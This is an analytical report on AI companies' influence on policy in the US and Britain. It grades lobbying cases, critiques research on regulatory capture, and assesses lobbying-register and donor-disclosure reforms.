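The Guardian reported in early 2025 that ministers had delayed Britain's AI bill partly because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. In June they postponed it for at least another year and considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Technology companies had frequent access to ministers in this period, and three leading developers signed voluntary agreements with the government. But ministers also wanted American investment and good relations with Trump, so they had reasons to wait whether or not companies asked them to.

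In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. This order is defensible, since most frontier developers are American and Britain can't easily regulate them alone. But it postpones binding rules until other governments agree, which could take years.

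AI companies did worse on copyright. In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. OpenAI wanted a broader exception with no opt-out. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against the proposal, and only 3% of those who answered the consultation's main question supported it. The House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for copyright owners to a data bill. Those attempts failed, but the resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to report on the subject.

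By March 2026 the government had stopped favouring the opt-out. It had given neither the companies their exception nor copyright owners the transparency rules they wanted. The creative industries were well organised and had famous supporters such as Elton John. Groups worried about frontier AI had no comparable industry behind them in Britain, which may help explain why they could not get a bill.

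### Grading the cases

In the table, "clear link" means that a company or business group asked for a change and an official document or a decision-maker connects the change to the request. The change might still have happened without the request.

| Case | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 amendments | Clear link | Anthropic's requests are public, and Wiener acknowledged them |
| SB 1047 veto | Several plausible causes | Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, and members of Congress also opposed the bill |
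| Cuts to SB 53 | Clear link | The official analysis attributes them to opponents' concerns |
| OpenAI's request for exemptions from SB 53 | Mostly a company defeat | The law allows only a narrow federal substitute |
| RAISE rewrite | Several plausible causes | Hochul faced industry pressure but also wanted to match California |
| Ban on state AI laws | Company defeat | The Senate removed it, and Congress has not passed another |
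| December 2025 executive order | Several plausible causes | Trump and his advisers already favoured light rules |
| AI Action Plan | Several plausible causes | Companies mostly got what Trump already wanted |
| Chip sales to China | Clear link | Trump described his bargaining with Huang |
| Federal action against Anthropic | Company defeat | Record lobbying did not prevent it |
| White House accord | Several plausible causes | Voluntary terms suited both the companies and Trump |
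| Delay to the British AI bill | Several plausible causes | Ministers also wanted investment and good relations with Washington |
| British copyright exception | Company defeat | Ministers dropped their preferred option |

Some of these grades depend on the company. The chip decision was a victory for Nvidia but a defeat for Anthropic, which had lobbied for tighter controls. OpenAI lost on the proposed ban on state laws, to Anthropic's relief. The business groups that opposed SB 53 got large concessions, but Anthropic still got a law it was willing to endorse.

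## What can research on regulatory capture prove?

Research on regulatory capture can show how AI companies try to influence policy, but the main studies of AI don't measure how often the companies succeed. Three of these studies use interviews, news articles and comments sent to federal agencies. Research on older industries comes closer to measuring companies' effect on policy, and some of its methods could work in studies of AI.

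### What experts believe

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews, including one group interview, in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, and four were with people at European or British organisations. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI models.

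Each interviewee saw a table of ways in which industry might influence policy, could add others, and said which mattered most in AI. These are the six channels they named most often and two they named less often, with definitions adapted from Wei and colleagues' longer version of the paper:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer officials towards some problems, goals or remedies and away from others | 15 |
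| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials, meet them privately or speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people with technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or news outlets | 7 |
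| Donations and gifts | Companies give money to campaigns or gifts to officials | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Interviewees said companies set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, and by promoting their own safety policies as a model for the law. They said companies also like to move debates on to technical details, where the companies know more than anyone else. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

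These numbers show in how many interviews experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Anyone who works on AI in Washington constantly hears the argument about China, so nearly every expert will mention it, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. If a private phone call stopped a bill, only two people might know about it, and it might not come up in any interview. The experts also follow the same news and often know each other, so their 15 mentions of agenda-setting are not independent observations.

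The answers also depend on when the interviews took place. Only four experts mentioned donations and gifts, but they were interviewed before Leading the Future existed. Experts would probably mention donations far more often today.

Wei and colleagues report that most interviewees did not think US AI policy was already captured, and they warn readers not to conclude that it was. They also studied only companies. Kevin Wei was a fellow at RAND, which had helped with Biden's executive order a few months earlier, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the research. Leaving out think tanks and philanthropists doesn't make the findings about companies wrong, but it means the study can't show whether companies have more influence than those groups.

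### What news articles report

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted the ways companies might capture AI regulation into 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what AI can do. They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

The articles came from two very different samples. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 at random from 100 articles that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories, which they selected as follows:

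1. They searched Google News for "artificial intelligence policy" together with "usa", "eu" or "uk". The search covered three periods around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025, and gave 24,629 results.
2. They kept only Reuters articles with at least one word from a list in the title. The list included "openai", "google", "musk", "summit", "antitrust" and words beginning with "regulat". This left 683 articles.
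3. They chose 181 by hand as relevant and credible, and sampled 75 of those.

The table shows how often some mechanisms and arguments appeared in each sample.

| | Researchers' collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of any mechanism | 79 | 170 |
| Lobbying | 40% of articles | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
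| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Argument that competitiveness should come first | 24% | 8% |

Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 articles in the first sample but only two of the 75 in the second. The researchers who collected the first sample were studying capture and looked for articles about it, while the second sample consists of ordinary Reuters news from around the summits. News agencies mostly report events, such as a fine or a new law, and lobbying can go on for months without producing one.

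Lobbying appears in 12% of the 100 articles. The share is that low only because three-quarters of the articles came from Reuters. With equal numbers from each source, it would have been about 21%. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is.

About half of the articles contained an argument against regulation. The two most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. Appeals to the national interest, such as the AI race, came next, followed by appeals to competitiveness. This fits what Wei and colleagues' interviewees said about agenda-setting, but it doesn't show that any official found the arguments persuasive.

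The search terms also affect which mechanisms appear. "Antitrust" and the names of large companies bring in stories about legal trouble, and Birhane and colleagues found many instances of companies ignoring or misinterpreting existing laws. A company that breaks a privacy law or exaggerates what its product can do has not necessarily influenced any rule. Many of the 249 instances would therefore not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires policy to move away from the public interest.

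Two members of the team labelled each article separately before comparing their labels. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and shared at least one for another 44. Exact matches are hard to achieve when there are 27 mechanisms and an article can contain several. But the two had no mechanism in common for the remaining 35 articles, even though both had helped to develop the definitions. For example, one labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, and the other did not.

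The annotators then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label that either of them still thought lacked evidence. This corrected simple mistakes and clarified some definitions, but it doesn't show that a different pair of readers would find the same 249 instances.

Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but their conclusions are much stronger than this allows. They write of the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture", describe a "growing threat" on their summary page, and urge policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. The average number of mechanisms per article did rise from about two to about three in early 2025, but this may only reflect what Reuters covered in the months after Trump returned to office. The list of mechanisms is more useful as a checklist for investigators than as a measure of capture.

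### What companies tell federal agencies

Before a federal agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and consider them. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that well-funded groups can dominate this process by submitting so much technical material that regulators and other groups can't keep up. She called this "information capture".

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in AI policy. They collected comments from 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. They removed attachments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 of the 13,698 comments. They then used a language model to find the sources each comment cited.

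A simple count of citations would be misleading because long comments contain more citations than short ones, some organisations always cite a lot, and some dockets require more evidence than others. Tran and colleagues used a regression that allows for all three to estimate how many sources each type of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length. The last column of the table is calculated from their estimates.

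| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | 95% confidence interval | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 times | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | – | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 times | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 times | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

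Businesses cited mostly websites, while universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also point out that the industry cites little evidence even though it calls for "evidence-based" policy.

Wagner was worried partly about volume, which a comparison of comments of equal length leaves out. Tran and colleagues estimate that doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business could match a university by writing twice as much. Businesses also sent 709 of the comments, more than any other type of commenter. The regression shows that their comments contain fewer citations for their length, but it doesn't show that regulators received less material from them.

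Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses and more than twice as many government sources. In total citations, they did not differ significantly from universities or civil society groups. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. If so, looking at companies alone understates how much evidence the industry supplies.

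The study therefore weakens only the claim that AI companies overwhelm regulators with cited evidence in public comments. It doesn't cover private meetings, campaign money or lobbying of Congress. A company that withholds what it knows about its models would also have few sources to cite, so the results are consistent with the information management described in nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews.

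Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information capture in the same month. They analysed 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies on all subjects. Industry comments focused on economic costs 63% of the time and law firms' comments on legal questions 67% of the time, while individuals raised a much wider range of concerns. Agencies have to consider costs and legal authority, so Spangher and colleagues say their data confirm Wagner's theory. But companies' focus on costs doesn't show that they dominate the outcome. The two studies disagree largely because one measured citations and the other subject matter, neither of which is a measure of influence.

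Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Of these, thirteen were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. So if regulators are relying too heavily on evidence that commenters produced themselves, the problem extends beyond industry.

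Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence mattered to regulators, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. They also did not examine how commenters used the sources they cited, so a misleading citation counts the same as a sound one.

### Do comments change final rules?

Researchers have studied this question for decades in other fields, and their answers vary. *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) cites several studies finding that comments affect how rules develop. In one, from 2006, Yackee and Yackee found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules. Tran and colleagues note that some earlier studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence.

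Agencies make small changes more readily than large ones. *When Will They Listen?*, a study published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, looked at rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy.

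An agency can also reply to a comment without conceding anything. In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly so that their rules will survive court challenges.

Spangher and colleagues found more signs of influence. When an agency modified a provision, it adopted wording from about 11% of the comments on that provision. For provisions that were new in the final rule, the figure was 26%. These figures cover only comments on text that changed, so the share for all comments must be lower. Shared wording also doesn't prove influence, since an agency and a commenter might both have taken it from a statute or a court ruling.

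Fan and Yao (2026) show in *Who Gets Heeded?* how easily a correlation can mislead. They divided rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five comments addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others.

Controversy could explain that pattern even if comments had no effect, because controversial rules attract many comments and agencies also rewrite much of their text. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for those with many comments. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which is consistent with a large effect or with none.

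The EPA also revised about half of all the obligations, but Fan and Yao could match comments to only 5.6% of them. Unless their method missed many comments, most revisions must have had other causes. Fan and Yao suggest White House review, litigation and reconsideration by the agency itself.

These findings don't automatically apply to AI. Most of the AI rules that companies have fought over so far came from legislatures and presidents, who, unlike agencies, don't have to publish a draft and respond to comments.

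### Who paid for the comment

A regulator might give more weight to a company's argument when an independent charity makes it too. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether companies take advantage of this, using data on federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016 and on grants from companies' charitable foundations.

According to Chicago Booth, a grant of at least $5,000 made a nonprofit 76% more likely to comment within a year on a rule that the donor company had also commented on. For example, a 2% chance of commenting would rise to about 3.5%. The estimate allows for the possibility that companies simply fund groups with similar interests. The nonprofits' comments also resembled those of their donors.

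Bertrand and colleagues then looked at the final rules. An agency's discussion of a rule was closer to a company's comments when nonprofits the company had recently funded also commented. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the three AI studies, because it connects money to what an agency wrote. But the discussion in a final rule is separate from its binding requirements, and an agency can discuss an argument at length before rejecting it.

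Researchers could try the same method on AI policy, but they would need to know who funds whom. Safety donors' grants are easier to trace than technology companies' grants, so the method would miss more of the companies' influence than the donors'.

### Comparing drafts

One way to look for an effect on AI rules is to compare successive drafts with what companies asked for. A careful version would have four steps:

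1. Divide the first draft into separate requirements.
2. Record what every group asked for on each requirement, before looking at the final text.
3. Have readers who don't know who asked for what judge whether each change would make a company behave differently.
4. Compare the requirements that only the company opposed with similar ones that nobody opposed.

The third step needs people, or at least software that people have checked. Fan and Yao first used software that measured how similar two versions of an obligation were. Among the obligations with many comments, it classed 58 changes as mere editing. Human readers agreed that only 15 obligations in the whole group had been merely edited, because small changes in wording can have large effects, as when replacing "must" with "may" removes a duty.

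Anthropic's public letter on SB 1047 would allow part of this comparison for one bill, but companies rarely publish such detailed requests. The method also misses anything that happened before the first draft. If a company persuades officials never to propose audits, comparing the drafts will show no change. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research showing that organised interests have extensive influence both before and during the formal comment period. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the stage before a draft exists might matter most.

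### Using sudden changes

A stronger design uses a sudden change in money or access that has nothing to do with the policy. For example, in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues found that corporate foundations gave more to charities in a representative's district after the representative joined a congressional committee that mattered to the company. The charities' needs had presumably not changed, so the extra grants look political. This shows why companies gave the money, but not whether it changed any votes.

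For AI, researchers could use the sudden loss of a funder to study how lobbying affects bills. Suppose a trade group lobbies on AI bills in 20 states and wants the same ten changes in every bill, such as lower fines and no outside audits. One of its funders then goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons, and the group closes the ten state offices that this funder paid for. Each state passes one AI bill before the closures and one after, so the ten states that lost offices could adopt up to 100 of the group's changes in each period, as could the ten that kept them.

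| | Changes adopted before | Changes adopted after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states where the office closed | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | −20 |
| Ten states where the office stayed open | 45 of 100 | 40 of 100 | −5 |

The states that kept their offices also adopted five fewer changes, perhaps because voters had become more worried about AI. If the other states had followed the same trend, they would have gone from 50 to 45. They adopted only 30, so the offices seem to have been worth about 15 changes:

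(50 − 30) − (45 − 40) = 15

If the offices had stayed open, anyone simply counting changes would have credited the group with all 45, although legislators would have made about 30 of them anyway. The third test set out at the beginning was whether policy would have moved toward what the donor wanted without the money, and this design lets researchers answer it with a number.

The answer depends on the two sets of states having followed the same trend before the closures, which researchers could check using bills from earlier years. It would also be very uncertain. A legislature that accepts one of the group's changes will probably accept others, so the example effectively has 20 observations, one per state, rather than 200. The estimated effect is 1.5 changes per bill. If the before-and-after difference varied between states with a standard deviation of two changes, the 95% confidence interval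 would run from about −0.4 to 3.4, which includes zero. With 40 states, it would run from about 0.2 to 2.8. Only a few states have passed laws on frontier AI, so a real study might have to include bills on other AI issues, such as hiring or deepfakes.

Even a precise estimate of influence would not prove capture, because researchers would still have to show that the public was worse off. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation, fairness and competitiveness. Two researchers could agree that lobbying had removed an audit requirement but disagree about whether that was capture, if one cared most about preventing harm and the other about innovation.

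## What would stronger transparency rules reveal?

Stronger transparency rules would mostly show who pays for AI policy work and whom companies contact, sometimes years before journalists would otherwise find out. Some rules would also show what companies ask officials to do. None could show what a government would have done without the money, which is the hardest part of proving influence.

### Britain's lobbying register

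Britain's 2014 lobbying Act created a public register of consultant lobbyists, who lobby on behalf of paying clients. Under the section of the Act headed *Meaning of consultant lobbying*, people have to register if they meet three conditions:

1. They personally contact a minister or a permanent secretary (the top civil servant in a department) about laws, policy, contracts or similar decisions.
2. They do this for someone else, in the course of a business and for payment.
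3. They have a value added tax (VAT) registration, which is compulsory once a business's turnover passes £90,000.

Lobbying without registering is an offence for both the business and the individuals involved, according to *Guidance from the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists*.

Ministers added the VAT condition to spare small businesses, as Spotlight on Corruption's *The VAT exemption* explains. The condition also exempts some lobbyists based abroad. Philip Rycroft, a former top civil servant who reviewed foreign interference in British politics, wanted the government to close this loophole, Wingate reports in *'Wholly inadequate' lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says*.

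The biggest gap is in-house lobbying. A company's own employees don't have to register, however often they meet ministers. George Osborne can lobby a minister for OpenAI without registering, but a consultant hired by OpenAI to do the same would normally have to register.

The register had 240 entries in March 2025, up from 213 a year earlier, according to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Business Plan 2025 to 2026* (2025). Estimates of its coverage depend on whether they count lobbyists or organisations. Consultants make up about 20% of British lobbyists, Wingate reports. But at most 4% of the organisations in departments' published meeting records are on the register, according to Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026).

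### Records of ministers' meetings

The public has to rely on government records to learn about most in-house lobbying. Under the ministerial code, ministers report discussions of official business to their departments, including those at social occasions, and departments publish the details every quarter (Transparency International UK, 2024). A department therefore doesn't have to disclose a meeting held on the first day of a quarter until about three months later. Spotlight on Corruption (2026) notes that similar records cover permanent secretaries, directors general and some directors.

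Special advisers, who are ministers' political appointees, have to declare only their meetings with media executives. Ministers don't have to report WhatsApp messages, emails or unplanned phone calls. In November 2026 the Guardian revealed that Palantir had used WhatsApp to lobby Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister, about applying its software to GP records. The exchange became public only because a campaign group made a freedom-of-information request.

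British and American records leave out different things:

| | US lobbying reports | British ministers' returns |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The lobbyist | The government |
| Spending | Yes | No |
| Official contacted | Only the house of Congress or agency | Yes, by name |
| Date | Only the quarter | Yes |
| Subject | Issue codes and a description | A few words |
| What the company wanted | No | Rarely |

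The British descriptions can be almost useless. Some of the most common in 2025 were "to discuss the industrial strategy" and "to discuss trade strategy", according to Transparency International UK.

Scotland's separate lobbying register suggests what a fuller one at Westminster could reveal. It covers in-house lobbyists, who must state the purpose of each contact. Transparency International UK found 103 AI-related meetings with Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament since 2022. Lobbyists argued for more use of AI or for infrastructure such as data centres in 63% of them, and discussed the risks in only 9%. The lobbyists write these descriptions themselves, so they may leave out awkward parts of the conversation. But the same count would be impossible for Westminster meetings recorded only as "to discuss AI".

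Transparency International UK also counted all recorded AI-related contacts with British ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. The number rose from 42 in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025. The true increase could be smaller, because officials may now mention AI where they once wrote "technology". The total could also be too low, because it leaves out the undisclosed meetings held by Varun Chandra, the Number 10 adviser.

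### The proposed British register

In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the government's ethics watchdog, called for a register of all lobbying. The prime minister at the time, Keir Starmer, had asked for the review after a scandal over Peter Mandelson, whom he had appointed ambassador to Washington and then sacked. The commission made 37 recommendations, according to Durrant, in *Andy Burnham can make his immediate mark on ethics in public life*. These are the most relevant to AI, as described in Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) and by Allott (2026), in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*:

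- In-house lobbyists would have to register, as would charities and think tanks that lobby.
- Lobbyists would report their contacts with government, what they lobbied on and how their organisation gets its money.
- The rules would cover contact with special advisers and with civil servants down to the level of director.
- Departments would submit meeting records every month, and the government would publish them within two months.
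- Those records would include WhatsApp messages and informal meetings, such as those at party conferences.
- Officials would refuse lobbying meetings with organisations that had not registered.

Under these rules, any meetings Chandra held in October 2024 would have been public by about the start of 2025. The Guardian revealed them in May 2026.

The commission also suggested raising the maximum fine from £7,500 to £75,000. That would help only if someone imposed the fines. The American maximum is $200,000, but prosecutors took no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025.

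Harry Rich, then the registrar, defended a narrower register in evidence to MPs. He thought the question was "finely balanced", but concluded that the register should cover only consultants if ministers' own records were good enough to show everyone else's lobbying. This would save companies from reporting meetings that the government had already recorded, but it would rely on departments to report their own contacts fully. If both sides had to report, a journalist could look for meetings that appeared in only one set of records.

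A full register would need an Act of Parliament. Baroness Hayter, a Labour peer, has introduced a bill to add in-house lobbyists to the existing register. It passed its second reading in the House of Lords on 3 July 2026, but neither the government nor the Conservatives supported it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Proposed law would shine 'sunlight' on UK Government lobbying*. By late November, UK Parliament's *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill [HL]* (2026) listed no papers published after 10 July.

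The government said it would consider the Ethics and Integrity Commission's report carefully. In its October *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards*, the commission urged Andy Burnham to speed up reform. A week later its chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote in *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that "momentum has slowed".

Parliament has made more progress on political donations. The Representation of the People Bill is meant to make political finance more transparent and counter foreign interference. MPs amended it to carry out many of Rycroft's recommendations, and it had reached the Lords by summer 2026, according to the House of Lords Library's *Representation of the People Bill*. But British donation law covers money for parties, politicians and election campaigners, and doesn't require think tanks to name their donors.

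### What think tanks have to disclose

Most think tanks in both countries have to publish accounts but not a list of donors. The amount the public can learn depends on an organisation's legal form:

| Organisation | What the public can see | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| British charity | Annual accounts, if its income is above a low threshold | Most donors' names |
| British company, such as the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) | Accounts and directors | Donors' names |
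| US private foundation, such as Good Ventures | Every grant it makes, and its own large donors | What recipients agreed to do in return |
| US public charity, such as RAND or Horizon | Tax return, including top salaries and larger grants it makes | Donors' names |
| US 501(c)(4) group, such as Build American AI | Tax return | Donors' names, unless they gave specifically for certain election spending |

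A US public charity must give the names of its large donors to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, which keeps them confidential. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) groups have not had to send the IRS their donors' names, though they must keep a record of them.

These rules make Dustin Moskovitz's money easier to trace than a technology company's. Reporters found out about Larry Ellison's donations to TBI because American law made his foundation list its grants, even though British law did not make the institute name him. American foundations also have to list grants they have approved but not yet paid, so their returns can reveal a pledge before the money arrives.

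The information can be very late. A foundation's return is due four and a half months after the end of its financial year, and the foundation can get an automatic six-month extension. A grant made in January 2025 might not appear until November 2026. By then, a government could have adopted a policy that the grant helped to shape.

Witnesses before Congress have to disclose little about private funding. House rules require witnesses from outside government to list federal grants and contracts from the past three years that relate to the hearing, and money from foreign governments. They must also say if they are a director or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. A RAND researcher testifying to the House on AI would have to list relevant federal contracts but not RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy. The Senate, where Jeff Alstott of RAND testified in September 2023,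 has no equivalent rule that covers all its committees.

### Proposals and their legal status

In the United States, the most important reforms would cover more lobbyists and more donors. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, employees who spend less than 20% of their time lobbying don't count as lobbyists. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act would count anyone paid to influence the government, including former officials who plan campaigns but don't contact officials themselves. But lobbying reports could still list many issues together.

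Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's DISCLOSE Act would require groups that spend more than $10,000 on elections to name anyone who gave them at least $10,000. It would also trace money that one group passes to another. Public First's super PACs got most of their money from a group that keeps its donors private, while Leading the Future's super PACs already name theirs. The bill might reveal more about donors who want strict AI rules than about those who want light ones. But donors could stay private by barring the group from spending their money on elections, a condition Anthropic placed on its first gift to Public First Action.

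| Reform | Who proposed it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| A register of all British lobbying | Ethics and Integrity Commission; Baroness Hayter has a narrower bill | Needs an Act; the government has not backed Hayter's bill |
| Monthly British meeting records that include advisers and WhatsApp | Ethics and Integrity Commission | The government could do this without an Act, but had not by November 2026 |
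| Funding details for British think tanks that lobby | Ethics and Integrity Commission | Part of the proposed register, so it also needs an Act |
| A wider US definition of a lobbyist | Elizabeth Warren | Introduced in 2018 and again later, but not law |
| Named donors for US nonprofits that spend on elections | Sheldon Whitehouse | Blocked in the Senate in 2022; not law |
| Fuller records for US officials with ethics waivers | Warren and seven colleagues asked how many days David Sacks had worked | A request, not a bill; the law already lets anyone ask for a copy of a waiver |
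| Published details of British secondments | Spotlight on Corruption | A campaign group's proposal that goes further than the commission's |

American bills on think-tank money have mostly concerned foreign governments. For example, the Fighting Foreign Influence Act, which Representative Jared Golden introduced in 2022, would not make a think tank reveal a gift from an American technology company.

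### Five cases

Five cases from the AI debate show what these reforms might have added:

| Case | How it became public | What stayed hidden | What would have shown it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison's donations to TBI | The institute's accounts, US tax filings, freedom-of-information requests and staff interviews | How much of the pledged money has arrived, and on what terms | A register that shows how lobbying organisations get their money |
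| Horizon fellows in Congress | Horizon's own website and its funders' grant records | Who gave through donor-advised funds, and which bills the fellows worked on | A public list of fellows, their hosts and their funders |
| Build American AI | Its public link to Leading the Future | Its donors and how much each gave | A donor disclosure law that covers issue advertising |
| Sacks's waivers | His ethics filings and the waivers | The value of his investments, the dates of sales and the days he worked | Immediate publication of waivers, with values and sale dates |
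| Secondments to DSIT | LinkedIn, political donation records and news reports | What some of the secondees worked on | A regular list of secondees, their employers and their duties |

The benefit would probably be greatest in the Ellison case. Reporters spent four months on interviews and had to find the donations in American tax filings. With an annual funding declaration, anyone reading the institute's proposals on public data could have known by about 2022 that the founder of Oracle was paying for much of its work. But only insiders and internal documents could show whether staff were promoting Oracle, which is the more serious allegation.

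Some of the evidence was already public. Awo Ablo sat on the boards of both the institute and Oracle, according to Lighthouse Reports, and both organisations have to name their directors. The proposed British platform could help by putting records in one place. People researching British lobbying currently have to search dozens of websites and hundreds of spreadsheets.

None of the proposed reforms in the table would create a public list of congressional fellows. The DISCLOSE Act might not cover Build American AI if its advertisements discussed AI policy without supporting or attacking candidates. Prompt publication would have revealed Sacks's AI waiver about three months earlier.

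A published description of Tom Westgarth's duties on secondment from TBI to DSIT could have shown whether he helped to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan or only to carry it out. Publishing just his name would have added little, because he had already announced the move on LinkedIn.

### Donor privacy

The main legal obstacle in the United States is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2021. California required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general the same list of large donors that they gave the IRS. The state was supposed to keep the lists confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online.

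The court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. It held that a disclosure rule must be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. Preventing fraud, California's aim, was important enough, but the state collected donor lists from tens of thousands of charities every year and rarely used them in investigations. The court thought this burdened donors' freedom to associate too heavily.

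A law requiring every think tank to publish the names of all its donors would therefore be hard to defend in court. Narrower laws have a better chance of surviving. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure by paid lobbyists in 1954, and in *Citizens United* (2010) eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure for election advertising. *Bonta* did not overrule either decision. Disclosure would be hardest to justify for a think tank that publishes research and seldom lobbies, because the government would have to explain why the public needs to know its donors.

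Privacy also protects people who aren't rich. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the civil rights group NAACP, whose members had faced threats and lost jobs. OpenAI's subpoena to Encode in 2025 shows that a small critic of an AI company may also have reasons to keep its contacts private. A high disclosure threshold would protect most small donors, and a law could exempt donors who face a real risk of harassment. These concerns are a weak reason to keep secret the identity of someone who gives tens of millions of dollars to influence a law.

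### Costs and evasion

Baroness Finn, speaking for the Conservatives, argued that Hayter's bill would cover almost everyone who contacts a minister on behalf of an employer. Registered lobbyists pay £1,000 a year, and Finn said that a small business registering two people would pay £2,000, according to Westminster Brief's *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill [HL]* (2026). That would be about 3% of the £70,000 profit she gave as typical for a small business, but a negligible amount for Google. A flat fee could make it harder for small groups to reach ministers, to whom they already have less access than large companies.

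The commission proposes charging smaller organisations less. The paperwork may not be very hard. When GAO interviewed American lobbyists about their quarterly reports, 85 of the 95 who answered said complying was very or somewhat easy. But they lobby for a living, and a charity with two employees might find it harder. The British registrar's office would also need more people, since it had only three staff besides the registrar in July 2026. Canada's register has about 8,000 entries and Scotland's about 1,500, so a larger system is possible.

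Evasion is harder to prevent. In Scotland, lobbyists have to declare a video call but not the same call with the camera off. In the United States, the number of registered lobbyists fell after Congress tightened the rules in 2007, and researchers who study the industry think many people kept doing similar work without registering. A British register that covered ministers but not their advisers would encourage lobbyists to call the advisers.

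This is a good argument for broad definitions, but not for having no rules. A company that lobbies through an unrecorded phone call loses some of the convenience of an ordinary meeting. Former staff, rivals or freedom-of-information requests may still expose the call, and a missing entry would then be evidence that the company or the official had broken the rules.

### Does disclosure change behaviour?

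Disclosure can change behaviour when somebody with power over the donor objects. Super PACs have to name their donors, so OpenAI employees knew about Greg Brockman's first gift to Leading the Future, and he dropped plans for another after the employees objected. Supporters of disclosure would call this accountability, while opponents could say it shows how publicity discourages people from taking part in politics.

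Most donors don't seem to react so strongly. Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer compared contributions to state election campaigns between 2000 and 2008, as some states made donors' details easier to see. They found that, on average, fewer than one donor per candidate stopped giving as a result. These were mostly ordinary campaign donors, so the finding may not apply to people who chose a 501(c)(4) group to keep their names private.

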